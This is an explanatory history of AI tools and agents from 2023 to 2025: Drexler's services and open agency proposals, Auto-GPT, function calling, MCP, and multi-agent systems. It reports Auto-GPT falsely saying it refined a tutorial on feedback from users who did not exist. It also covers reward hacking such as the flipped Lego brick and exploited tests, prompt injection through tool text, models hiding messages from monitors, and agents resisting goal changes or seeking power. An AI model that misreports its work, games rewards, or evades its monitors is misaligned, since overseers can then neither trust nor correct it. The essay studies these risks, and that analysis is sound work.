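OpenAI also put limits outside the model, so they held whatever text the model produced. The browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms, which ruled out most transactions. The interpreter ran code in an isolated environment with no internet access and limited time and resources. Outside plugins were harder to limit because they were often meant to act in the world. Before the launch, testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent email, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection,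 in which text from an outside source acts as an instruction to the model.

OpenAI has since withdrawn plugins. It replaced them first with customised versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services, and later with apps that use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools.

### Auto-GPT and the open-ended loop

Also in March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that called OpenAI's models repeatedly to pursue a user's goals. The user gave it a role and a list of goals. The model then generated the tasks, the plan and the next command, and the scaffold ran the command and returned the result. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a reading of the code by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes a modified ReAct loop with a second model call to criticise each proposed action. This gave Auto-GPT a proposer and a critic,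 as Drexler had recommended, but both were calls to the same OpenAI service with different prompts. They lacked the differences in training and information that he thought would make a critic independent.

Auto-GPT became popular very quickly, and one user set a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The results fell far short of users' goals. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, asked Auto-GPT to build a three-page website for an invented design company, with a privacy policy saying that the company collected no user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced a policy saying the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, and a home page praising a team of experienced developers who did not exist.

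In another session, Auto-GPT was writing a Windows tutorial and proposed testing it on a sample group of users. The reviewer was curious how it would find them and approved the step. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback, though there had been no users and the text had barely changed. Auto-GPT asked for approval before each step by default, but here the reviewer had approved a step that the program had no means of performing.

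Users could also approve the next hundred steps at once by typing `y -100`, or remove approvals altogether with "continuous mode". Auto-GPT's instructions advised against that mode because the program might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". BabyAGI, a similar program, never asked for permission. When the *Tom's Hardware* reviewer asked it for five tutorials, it kept rewriting its task list and starting again, and he had to stop it manually to avoid using up his OpenAI credit.

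Some people connected such programs to real accounts anyway. New Atlas' *The insane promise* quotes Joshua Browder, the chief executive of DoNotPay, who said he had given AutoGPT access to his bank, financial statements, credit report and email, and that he was $217.85 better off. Browder was promoting one of his company's products at the time, so this is weak evidence that the program worked.

Of these early systems, Auto-GPT was the furthest from Drexler's definition of a service. It had no built-in limit on time or resources, and the model could keep adding its own tasks. These features did little harm in 2023 because the models were poor at long tasks. The *Tom's Hardware* reviewer expected the programs to improve as the models did. The model-directed loop later became the basis of coding agents.

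AutoGPT's developers now describe the original program, renamed AutoGPT Classic, as a finished experiment that they no longer support. They direct users to the AutoGPT Platform, where people assemble agents from ready-made or custom blocks. This gives people back some control over the order of steps, although the agents can run continuously, according to AutoGPT's guide to the platform.

### Function calling makes the format reliable

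Until mid-2023, most developers who wanted a model to use a tool had to explain a format in the prompt and write code to find the request in the model's reply. A missing bracket in the reply could break the program. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained to recognise when a function was needed and to return its arguments as JSON. For example, the model would turn a request to email Anya about coffee into a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a message.

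In a blog post that day, Willison (2023) recognised this as essentially the ReAct pattern, with the developer's own code running each function. The training made the pattern dependable enough for ordinary products. Developers could let the model choose the function or choose it themselves, so the same feature could serve a model-directed loop or a fixed workflow.

OpenAI let developers keep using a version of a model identified by its date, and promised not to make changes that would affect that version's outputs. This matches Drexler's separation of learning from acting, but the promise lasted only as long as OpenAI offered the version, which in 2023 was about a year.

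OpenAI also warned in the announcement that text returned by a tool could cause a model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask for the user's confirmation before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase, but left each developer to decide whether to require that confirmation. OpenAI soon replaced the original `functions` setting with a more general one called `tools`, and other companies adopted much the same format.

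### Why developers added tools

Most of the reasons developers gave for adding tools concerned usefulness. Karpas and colleagues wanted current information, access to private databases and exact arithmetic. Schick and colleagues gave similar reasons and also cited models' invented facts and weak performance in less common languages. LangChain's early documentation said that powerful applications often needed other sources of computation or knowledge besides the model. OpenAI's stated reasons for plugins were user demand, access to current and personal data, computation, and the ability to order food or book flights. Its main reason for function calling was reliability.

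Trained specialists became less important partly because of cost. Karpas and colleagues noted that a model tuned for one task usually beat a general model at it, but tuning and running many large models was impractical, so they kept one large model and added small experts. As general models improved, developers could drop many of those experts too, and keep the calculators, databases and web services that did something a language model could not. Drexler had expected efficiency to favour narrow systems, but here it favoured a broad model that many customers could share.

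Several of these documents discuss safety, usually as a problem that tools create. Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to the outside world might take harmful actions, and chose test environments in which it could not buy anything or edit Wikipedia. Karpas and colleagues list a "safe fallback" among MRKL's benefits, but they mean only that the general model answers when no expert fits.

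OpenAI came closest to giving safety as a reason. In its announcement, it described plugins as tools designed "with safety as a core principle", which is a claim about how it built them. It also argued that tools could have some safety benefits, because links to sources would let users check answers, and models that did thorough, interpretable research might help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But it said that plugins could also increase the risk from mistaken or misaligned actions.

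Unlike Drexler, these developers did not argue that dividing work among bounded systems would keep a very capable AI from pursuing its own goals. Their motives mattered more for his safety argument than for his forecast, because developers who had adopted MRKL's separate experts for accuracy and cost had little reason to keep them once a single general model could do the same work.

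## 2023: the open agency model and the first dispute over who was right

By early 2023, general language models were doing many of the jobs that Drexler had expected specialised services to do. That February, a month before ChatGPT gained plugins, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposed dividing a large task into roles, regardless of which systems fill them. In an open agency, which he presented as an alternative to the unitary agent, the separate roles are proposing plans, criticising them, choosing among them and carrying them out.

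### From a goal to an action

Suppose a company wants to build a factory, one of Drexler's examples of a task that suits an open agency. The managers write a prompt that gives the goal, a budget, a deadline and perhaps a sketch of the plan they want. They send it to several generative models, and each returns several plans. People already use language models in a similar way when they ask for several outputs and discard most of them.

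Other models act as critics, and one might estimate costs while another looks for safety problems. The managers read the best plans along with the critics' findings and choose a plan. In a second post that March, Drexler wrote that choosing is a human role and that AI systems help evaluate and explain the options.

Other systems then carry out the parts of the chosen plan. One may order steel while another applies for permits, each with its own schedule and budget. They act in small steps so that separate monitoring systems can check the results and people can revise the plan. If the ground turns out to be too soft for the foundations, the managers ask for new plans.

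Drexler thought the open agency model would ease several worries about unitary agents. A unitary agent may resist attempts to change its goal, but people can change a planning model's goal by changing its prompt. An agent may also keep its plans secret, whereas an open agency has to write them down so that other systems can follow them. Limits on time and money give it less opportunity to seek power. The arrangement should also tolerate faults, because a bad plan has to get past critics and people, and a bad action affects only one step. Drexler was designing for models that usually do roughly what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes.

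He recommended an open agency for work that needs many skills coordinated over time, but not for every task. Driving a car, for example, calls for fast decisions, and a single agent may do it efficiently and safely.

### Roles and competence

Drexler noted that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so any or all of the roles could go to large, very capable models. One model could therefore write the plans, criticise them under a second prompt and carry out the steps under a third. Drexler thereby accepted much of what Ngo and Shah had predicted about integrated systems, but kept a visible structure outside the model.

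In his March post, where he called such systems role architectures, Drexler argued that dividing the work can make sense even if one model can do everything, because adding roles takes little effort. A new role often needs only a new prompt, and a second opinion requires more computing time but no extra salary. The model can even help design the roles, since planning a workflow is itself a task.

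Drexler also answered an objection based on the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple learning systems with plenty of computing power tend to beat systems that researchers structure by hand. He argued that the lesson concerns how developers build and train models, and that people can still use a simply built model in a structured workflow. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that such a workflow will do better than a loop in which the model's own output determines the steps. Ngo's earlier doubt that people know how to divide up thinking applies to roles as much as to modules.

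Drexler wanted most roles to consist of episodic tasks, in which a fixed model starts without memories of earlier work, does one job and stops. The job can still concern the distant future, since a model can write a ten-year plan in a few minutes.

Persistent memory weakens this protection. Drexler accepted that some tasks need it, such as adding designs to an engineering library. He wanted people to be able to audit what systems store and how they use it, but conceded that this might be difficult. He also described how memory could arise even if no one builds a place to store it. If a company's models can read the internet and people post the models' outputs there, the models may later read their own earlier work.

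The 2023 posts change the list of six properties as follows.

| Property in 2019 | Revised property in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Specialised components | Dropped as a requirement. The roles are specialised, but one general model may fill them all |
| Tasks bounded in scope, resources and time | Kept, through budgets, short episodes and actions in small steps |
| Goals supplied from outside for each task | Kept. People write the goal as a prompt |
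| Learning kept apart from acting | Kept for the trained model. Some tasks may use stored memory, which people should be able to audit |
| Composition through interfaces that people can inspect | Narrowed. People must be able to follow plans and actions, but some exchanges between planning models may be opaque |
| Diverse components that check one another without colluding | Kept, but harder to achieve when one model fills every role |
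| No general requirement to inspect plans | Added. Critics and people examine a plan before any system carries it out |

People can object earlier when they inspect a plan than when they approve each tool call. With the accounts assistant described earlier, the clerk approves one payment at a time. In an open agency, the clerk would see the plan for the whole month's invoices and could reject it before any payment was made.

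Dropping the requirement also puts the critics' independence in doubt. Two copies of one model have the same training, which makes collusion easier according to Drexler's 2019 conditions. He suggested varying the models through further training and different prompts, but gave no measure of how different they must be.

### What the first readers doubted

One commenter on Drexler's February post calculated that people who choose one finished plan from *N* convey at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what they want. Even if they could read four billion proposals, their choice would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. If people compared the proposals two at a time, and the models revised their work after each comparison, the same number of proposals would yield two billion bits.

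The calculation gives a sound limit on what selection alone can achieve. But people using an open agency can also express their wishes through a detailed prompt and repeated revisions, so the result is a reason to rely more on the prompt and revisions than on the final choice.

Another commenter worried that human decisions would make an open agency too slow to compete commercially or to stop a hostile AI. A reader who defended the approach replied that software could do the evaluation in real time by querying perhaps 10 to 20 AI models and comparing their answers, and that people could not check the terabytes of instructions for something like nanotechnology anyway. The commenter had assumed that people would take part in each decision, and withdrew the objection. But this version is faster because it removes the human choice that Drexler included in his March post.

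A third objection was that having many parts doesn't make a system's goals easy to change. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many members and are notoriously hard to redirect. The same commenter pointed out that developers could also give a unitary agent a time limit and a budget. This is a strong point, because it means much of the protection Drexler described doesn't depend on dividing roles. The main reason to divide them would be to get independent checks.

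Readers of the March post worried that models might learn to hide messages to one another in ordinary language. Drexler agreed that using human language doesn't guarantee that people can understand an exchange. He would accept opaque communication among the models that develop and test proposals, as long as the finished plan consisted of concrete actions, with explanations that stood up to scrutiny. People would then have to judge a plan without being able to follow all the work that produced it.

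### Drexler reviews his own report

In July 2023, Drexler commented on how most parts of the 2019 report had held up. He thought its abstract model fitted events quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's comment in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems can act without learning as they go | Confirmed. Language models also show that a system can learn a great deal without acting |
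| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | He had expected this, but a single general technology now provided many different services |
| A general agent only hides the complexity of a system of services | Weakened significantly, though not decisively, because one model can hold so many abilities |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Services had made them less valuable, but people would probably build them |
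| Developers can readily prevent collusion | Still plausible, because they can vary the models and need not give them shared memory |
| People can oversee very fast AI research from outside it | Not yet tested, because such research had not occurred |

Drexler argued that the forecast fit well because developers were combining the models with other software and adapting them to particular tasks through prompts and further training. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. That is true of many products from 2023, but it also makes the forecast easier to satisfy. If any general model in a bounded role counts as a service, almost every chatbot feature confirms the forecast. Ngo had warned that the concept could become too broad to be useful.

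His largest concession was that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought". That leaves less time to build the security services he had hoped would come first. He also found language models' behaviour far from reassuring, because a prompt can lead one to play an agent with dangerous goals. He still expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

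A commenter disputed the claim that general agents offer no compelling value. They said services may do everything a productive business needs, but someone who simply wants more money would value an agent that could earn it in any way it found, with hardly any supervision. Another commenter argued that military competition would favour unitary agents because they decide faster and keep the whole situation in view, so friendly ones would be needed as guards. A reader replied that armed forces want weapons that stay the same after testing, which rules out a system that modifies itself. The second commenter answered that the advantage came from speed and a single view of the situation, and did not require self-modification. These objections leave Drexler's claim strongest for work in which people have time to compare plans.

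### One model for many tasks

That summer Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who still agreed with much of the 2019 report, wrote that he thought it had missed foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks at much lower cost. He had read the report as describing a future in which developers train a new model for every task, starting with the cheapest to automate, so that automation spreads gradually through the economy.

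He used invented prices to show why foundation models change this picture. Suppose that automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. Then *n* tasks cost

*n* × $1 trillion.

Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion to train and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The total is

$999 billion + *n* × $1 billion.

The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with a shared one. An economy could therefore go suddenly from almost no automation to a great deal. Barnett acknowledged that the suddenness was debatable, because models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had gradually become more general.

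High training costs also mean that only a few companies can supply the leading models, and a fault in one of those models may carry over to services throughout the economy. But a small number of suppliers is easier to control, and Barnett thought this might roughly cancel out the danger. He still expected some specialisation, because small models are cheaper to run and a translation service, for example, doesn't need a model that could manage a company.

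One reader objected that the report had never predicted many separate developers, and recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole system of services on one floor of the DeepMind building. Barnett agreed that the model allowed for such concentration and described his argument as an update to it. In his July review, Drexler accepted much the same point, admitting that he had expected specialised systems. Barnett's criticism of the forecast of specialised components is therefore right, but it doesn't address whether bounded roles make a general model safer.

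### Whether copies add up to one agent

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought Drexler did not deserve this credit. The commenter argued that the millions were copies of GPT-4 with the same values and memories and no rival factions. An economy of separately built AI parts had been possible, but the industry had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". The commenter thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the unitary-agent view, had come closer to the truth.

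Barnett replied that the copies of GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate to achieve long-term goals. He said that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had described, and that a prompt could change the values a copy displayed. The commenter agreed that prompts mattered at the time but expected goals to depend increasingly on training, and said companies were already trying to train values into their models. The commenter thought that dangerous systems would probably be larger models that ran in loops like Auto-GPT's and learned as they worked, and that different prompts would then cause little conflict between copies.

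Barnett judged unity by whether the copies acted together, and in 2023 they plainly did not. The commenter was concerned with whether the copies would have any reason to disagree if they did act. That concern matters more for an open agency, because a critic is useful only if it can disagree with a mistaken or deceptive planner. A copy with a new prompt may well catch a slip in arithmetic, but it is less likely to catch an error that comes from the training it shares with the planner.

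In a later interview, Kokotajlo applied the same reasoning to political power. He argued that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three leading AIs, about ten minds would make almost all the decisions.

### Whether one part contains the whole problem

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a more basic objection in 2022. He wrote short dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, warning that he might be misrepresenting them. His imaginary Drexler suggests splitting AI into isolated services, none of which has goals for the future. Soares replies that the parts may "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", in which case they won't matter much, or else one of them will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again.

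Soares was particularly worried about the sharp left turn, his term for the point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He thought Drexler was trying to avoid this problem by having people use limited AI to make the world safe before anyone built a general system, but he expected general systems to arrive first.

In a later forum discussion, one participant replied that the services model had never required limited intelligence, since its argument about collusion concerned superintelligent systems. The open agency model explicitly allows very capable models in every role.

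David Dalrymple's open agency architecture, a related proposal from December 2022, also allows one part to contain a general intelligence. Its safety depends on giving that part a formal specification of what people want and checking mathematically that its results meet the specification. In the same discussion, a defender of the architecture accepted that it avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system humanity could defer to forever.

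Soares's dilemma assumes that general intelligence brings dangerous goals with it. In 2023, GPT-4 was useful across a wide range of tasks, and in ordinary use it did not appear to pursue long-term goals of its own. This is evidence that a system can have general intelligence without dangerous goals, though Soares was mainly concerned with more capable systems, for which there was no evidence either way.

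How much an open agency would help with such a system depends on how the agency's roles are filled. If one model with hidden aims writes the plan, reviews it and reports on the results, all three come from the same untrustworthy source, and Soares's objection holds in full. Critics with different training would weaken that objection but not his forecast that general systems will arrive first. Drexler's July concession made that forecast more plausible.

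### Agents with readable plans

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offered a different defence of language-model systems. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they argued that agents built from these models are safer than agents trained directly to maximise a reward. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Examples include Auto-GPT and the characters in Smallville, a simulated town where GPT-3.5 wrote each character's plans from a file of that character's memories. One character set out to run in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for votes.

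A language agent is a unitary agent because it holds a goal, makes a plan and acts on it, but its files are readable. Drexler thought unitary agents were opaque and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the readable files made a large difference, for three reasons.

People can give a language agent its goal in words instead of a mathematical reward. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. Someone could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model would not treat flipping the brick as stacking it.

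A written goal should also carry over better to new situations. In another experiment, an AI that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when few chests were left to open. A language model can work out that spare keys are useless. Finally, people or other software can read the stored plans and disable an agent that plans to seize power.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated the possible effect with estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The table gives the probability of each step if someone has built AGI and the earlier steps have happened.

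| Step towards catastrophe | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

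The reductions are assumptions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said it was hard to assign precise probabilities and chose the figures to show what "very substantial" and "moderate" reductions might mean. The table shows that modest improvements at several steps multiply into a large one, but it is not independent evidence that language agents produce those improvements.

They considered whether a future model, which they called GPT-10, might have its own goals and write a party plan that secretly served them. They thought this would be difficult because the model would not know that its text controlled an agent. Since its training had ended, it could also pursue a long scheme only by storing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

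The first part of this answer is much less convincing now. The prompt for a tool-calling model lists the actions it can request, and companies now train models specifically to use tools, so the model has plenty of evidence that its output leads to action. The point about memory is better, but it assumes that someone reads the notes and that the notes describe the scheme openly.

Written reasoning may also fail to reveal why a model produced an answer. A 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which then gave reasons that never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a language agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 had not made the mistake when they tried similar prompts. But agents read web pages and emails that their developers didn't write, so nobody can guarantee that their prompts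 will be free of such hints.

A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's beliefs and desires text can capture, and what a language agent would do once the world had changed so much that its model lacked important concepts. In the journal version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discussed unfamiliar situations using the example of a mining submarine that discovers intelligent life on the seabed. They conceded that the agent might keep mining and do great harm, but answered that people might do the same and that the agent would probably still leave a readable explanation. However, the submarine in their example has no contact with the surface, so nobody could read the explanation in time to stop the submarine.

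In 2024, the philosopher Inchul Yum raised the separate problem that agents that follow instructions more reliably are also more useful to criminals and hostile states. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepted that there might be a difficult trade-off, but replied that Yum had counted harms, such as surveillance, that AI could cause with or without better alignment, and had left out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. To show that alignment makes people less safe overall, Yum would need to argue that it adds more risk from misuse than it removes from loss of control.

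The case for language agents depends on a contrast between agents that receive goals in words and agents that learn from rewards, and later training methods have also blurred that contrast. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who drew it, noted that rewards for human approval had already taught some language models to flatter their users. Developers have since rewarded models for completing tasks with tools, so a modern agent can receive its goal in a readable sentence and still have learned to do whatever earned the reward, as the robot with the Lego brick did.

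## 2024 to 2025: from fixed workflows to loops directed by the model

The distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. In a workflow, code fixes the order of steps, while an agent is a loop directed by the model.

Their advice was cautious, even though their company earns money from every model call. After working with dozens of teams, they reported that the most successful ones used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks. A single model call with some retrieved documents and a few examples was often enough. For tasks that needed more, they described five workflows.

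| Workflow | How it runs | When Anthropic recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output, and code can check the result in between | The task splits cleanly into fixed subtasks |
| Routing | A model or classifier sorts each input and sends it to a suitable prompt, tool or model | Inputs fall into distinct categories that software can tell apart |
| Parallelisation | Several calls work at once, on different parts of a task or on the same task for a vote | Speed matters, or several attempts give more confidence |
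| Orchestrator and workers | A central model divides the task, delegates the parts and combines the results | Nobody can predict the subtasks |
| Evaluator and optimiser | One call writes, another criticises, and the cycle repeats | Clear criteria exist, and feedback measurably improves the result |

An orchestrator chooses the subtasks, and an evaluator may decide when a draft is good enough. Anthropic classifies both designs as workflows, even though the model makes decisions that code would make in a prompt chain.

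Schluntz and Zhang recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. They therefore advised developers to test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm, and to set limits such as a maximum number of steps.

They saw the most promise in customer support and coding, partly because success is easy to measure in both. Some support companies already charged only for the cases their agents resolved. A supplier paid this way earns more from a system that finishes the job than from one that keeps returning to a person for the next step.

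### A standard connection for tools

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) offered developers a common way to connect models to other software. Until then, each AI application needed a separate connector for each service, so connecting 10 applications to 50 services could take 500 connectors. With a shared standard, it takes only 60 pieces of software, one for each application and each service.

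A company offers its service through an MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools and runs them when called. The AI application contains an MCP client, which fetches the list and puts the tool descriptions in the model's prompt. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. These ran locally at first, but Willison (2024) noted that the specification already described connections to remote servers.

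MCP appealed to companies because it gave models access to company data without the expense of a new connector each time. A year later, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* reported that developers had built thousands of servers and routinely gave agents access to hundreds or thousands of tools. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its protocol, but OpenAI also adopted it.

With MCP, many providers offer bounded functions through a common interface, which is close to the supply side of Drexler's model. Developers can also add a tool that searches for other tools, much as he imagined software matching each request to nearby services. But MCP servers mostly connect to conventional software, and a general model chooses among them.

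The protocol also changed who writes the interface. In the accounts assistant, the firm's programmers wrote the description of `pay_invoice` and knew what the code behind it did. With an outside server, another company writes both the description and the code. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents encountering unfamiliar tools whose descriptions vary widely in quality. A bad description can lead an agent to take the wrong approach. Anthropic's engineers had a model try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description for other agents. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

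### From typed functions to the screen and the shell

MCP still relies on named functions with defined arguments, but other tools introduced in the same period had far fewer restrictions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which Claude receives screenshots and returns mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser.

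In the supplier's invoice example, the scaffold can check each argument of a `pay_invoice` call against the firm's records. A computer-use call, however, may contain only an instruction to click at a point on the screen. That click could pay the invoice, delete it or open a menu, depending on what is on the screen at that moment. The schema can require two numbers for the position but can't limit the payment, so the firm has to set that limit elsewhere, for example through the permissions of the account the model uses.

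Shell commands, which an agent enters at the command line, are equally broad. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, work largely by running these commands and editing files.

The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do. Among standard tests of agents, WorkBench provides 16 tools for common business activities, while Terminal-Bench provides only two for tasks that range from system administration and security to training machine-learning models.

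With general tools, developers don't have to write a function for every action, and computer use can operate older programs that have no API. General tools also suit what models already know. Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to choose formats close to text that occurs naturally on the internet, which includes a lot of code and many shell commands. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries achieved the same goals better.

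Restricting a tool's arguments still prevents mistakes. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made errors with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after it changed folders. They changed the tool to always require the full path, and the errors stopped. They had spent more time improving the tools than the main prompt.

### A program inside a call

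Access to thousands of tools can make an agent expensive to run, because the model may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reaches the user's request. Tool results add more tokens. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives the whole transcript and then has to write it out again as an argument to the Salesforce tool. Anthropic estimated that this could add 50,000 tokens.

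In November 2025, Anthropic proposed that the model write a short program instead. The tools appear as files in a folder, and the model opens only the descriptions it needs. Its program fetches the transcript and passes it directly to Salesforce, so the text never enters the prompt. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. *Code execution with MCP*, by the industry analyst AIMultiple, found a smaller reduction of 77% in a small test. Both methods completed every task, and the programs took 7% longer on average.

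The method's main commercial benefit was a lower cost per task, but it can also protect privacy. A program can move customers' addresses from a spreadsheet to a database without passing them through the model. The scaffold can replace personal details with placeholders and restore the details only when the data reaches its destination. Developers can also write fixed rules about where each kind of data may go.

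Shell and Python tools already let a model carry out many actions with a single call, and code execution made this a recommended way to build agents. For example, one approved program might pay every invoice in a folder. Anthropic noted that running such programs requires a secure sandbox, resource limits, and monitoring, which direct tool calls need less.

Inside the program, code fixes the order of steps, as in a workflow. But a developer can test a workflow for weeks before using it on real accounts, whereas the model may write this program seconds before it runs. Anthropic also suggested letting agents save working programs for later use. An agent can then gain new abilities without retraining, which weakens Drexler's separation of learning from acting unless someone also tests the saved programs.

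### Training the choice of steps

ReAct had shown that a model could choose its own steps after reading a few examples. By 2025, companies were training that ability directly with reinforcement learning on long tasks. OpenAI, for instance, used this method for deep research, a product released in February 2025 that searches the web and writes reports. It also used the method for its o3 model, released in April.

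An agent's choice of action can be written as

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is the history of the task so far, including earlier calls and their results, and π is the rule that selects the next action *a*ₜ. In a model-directed loop, the model supplies nearly all of this rule, and reinforcement learning changes the model so that its choices lead to success more often.

In training on a coding task, for example, the model might attempt to fix the same bug eight times, using whatever sequence of searches, edits and test runs it produces. Software gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If three attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375. A common method then weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, which is +0.625 for a success and −0.375 for a failure. Training then makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those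 in the failed attempts less likely.

The reward covers the whole attempt, so it can reinforce decisions about which file to open, when to run a test and when to stop. Toolformer had learned only where a single call would help it predict the next few words. Training on whole tasks can teach a model to plan a sequence of calls and recover when one fails.

This training moved part of the scaffold's job into the model. A developer can read a rule in the scaffold's code to run the tests after every edit, but nobody can read the same habit in a trained model's weights. People can still observe it in the model's behaviour, and the model can stay fixed after release, as Drexler wanted.

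Coding was especially suitable for this kind of training because automated tests made the reward easy to compute and customers would pay for software that worked. But an attempt that passes by exploiting a gap in the tests earns the same reward as a proper repair, much as the robot earned its reward by flipping the Lego brick. Schluntz and Zhang noted that people still had to review whether a coding agent's solution met the wider needs of the system.

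### A lead agent and its subagents

As single loops improved, companies began to run several together. In Anthropic's research product, for example, which the company described in June 2025, an orchestrator called the lead agent plans how to research a user's question and delegates to other agents. It saves the plan to memory because the scaffold cuts off older text once the context (the text the model can take in at one time) exceeds 200,000 tokens.

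The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at once, each with its own prompt, tools and context. The subagents search in parallel, and each can use several tools at the same time. The lead agent combines their findings and either starts more searches or ends the research. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. Anthropic found that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

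A team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed to find them.

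Anthropic ran this test itself and did not hold token use equal. In its data, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, differences in token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

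At that price, teams of agents made commercial sense only for valuable tasks. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for them, because the parts of a program depend on one another and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

Early versions also divided the work badly. Some created 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers addressed this mostly by changing the lead agent's prompt. They instructed the agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries, and to use one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple facts and more than ten subagents for complex research. People can read these limits, but they are instructions to a model, and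 a scaffold does not necessarily enforce them.

### Why teams of models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven open-source multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Their failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the systems can't be ranked by these rates because they were tested on different tasks.

To find out why, six experts read 150 records of complete runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a fixed list of causes and developed 14 categories of failure from what they read. Three of the experts then labelled some of the runs independently and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 runs. Its labels were 94% accurate on a sample that people had also labelled.

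| Group of failures | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, failing to recognise that the task is finished, not following the task's requirements |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against the stated reasoning, drifting from the task, guessing instead of asking |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly, checking too little or not at all, stopping too early |

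One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and chief product officer. It wrote a chess program that did not follow the rules of chess but passed its reviews because the code compiled. In other runs, the product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev while keeping the same underlying model. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

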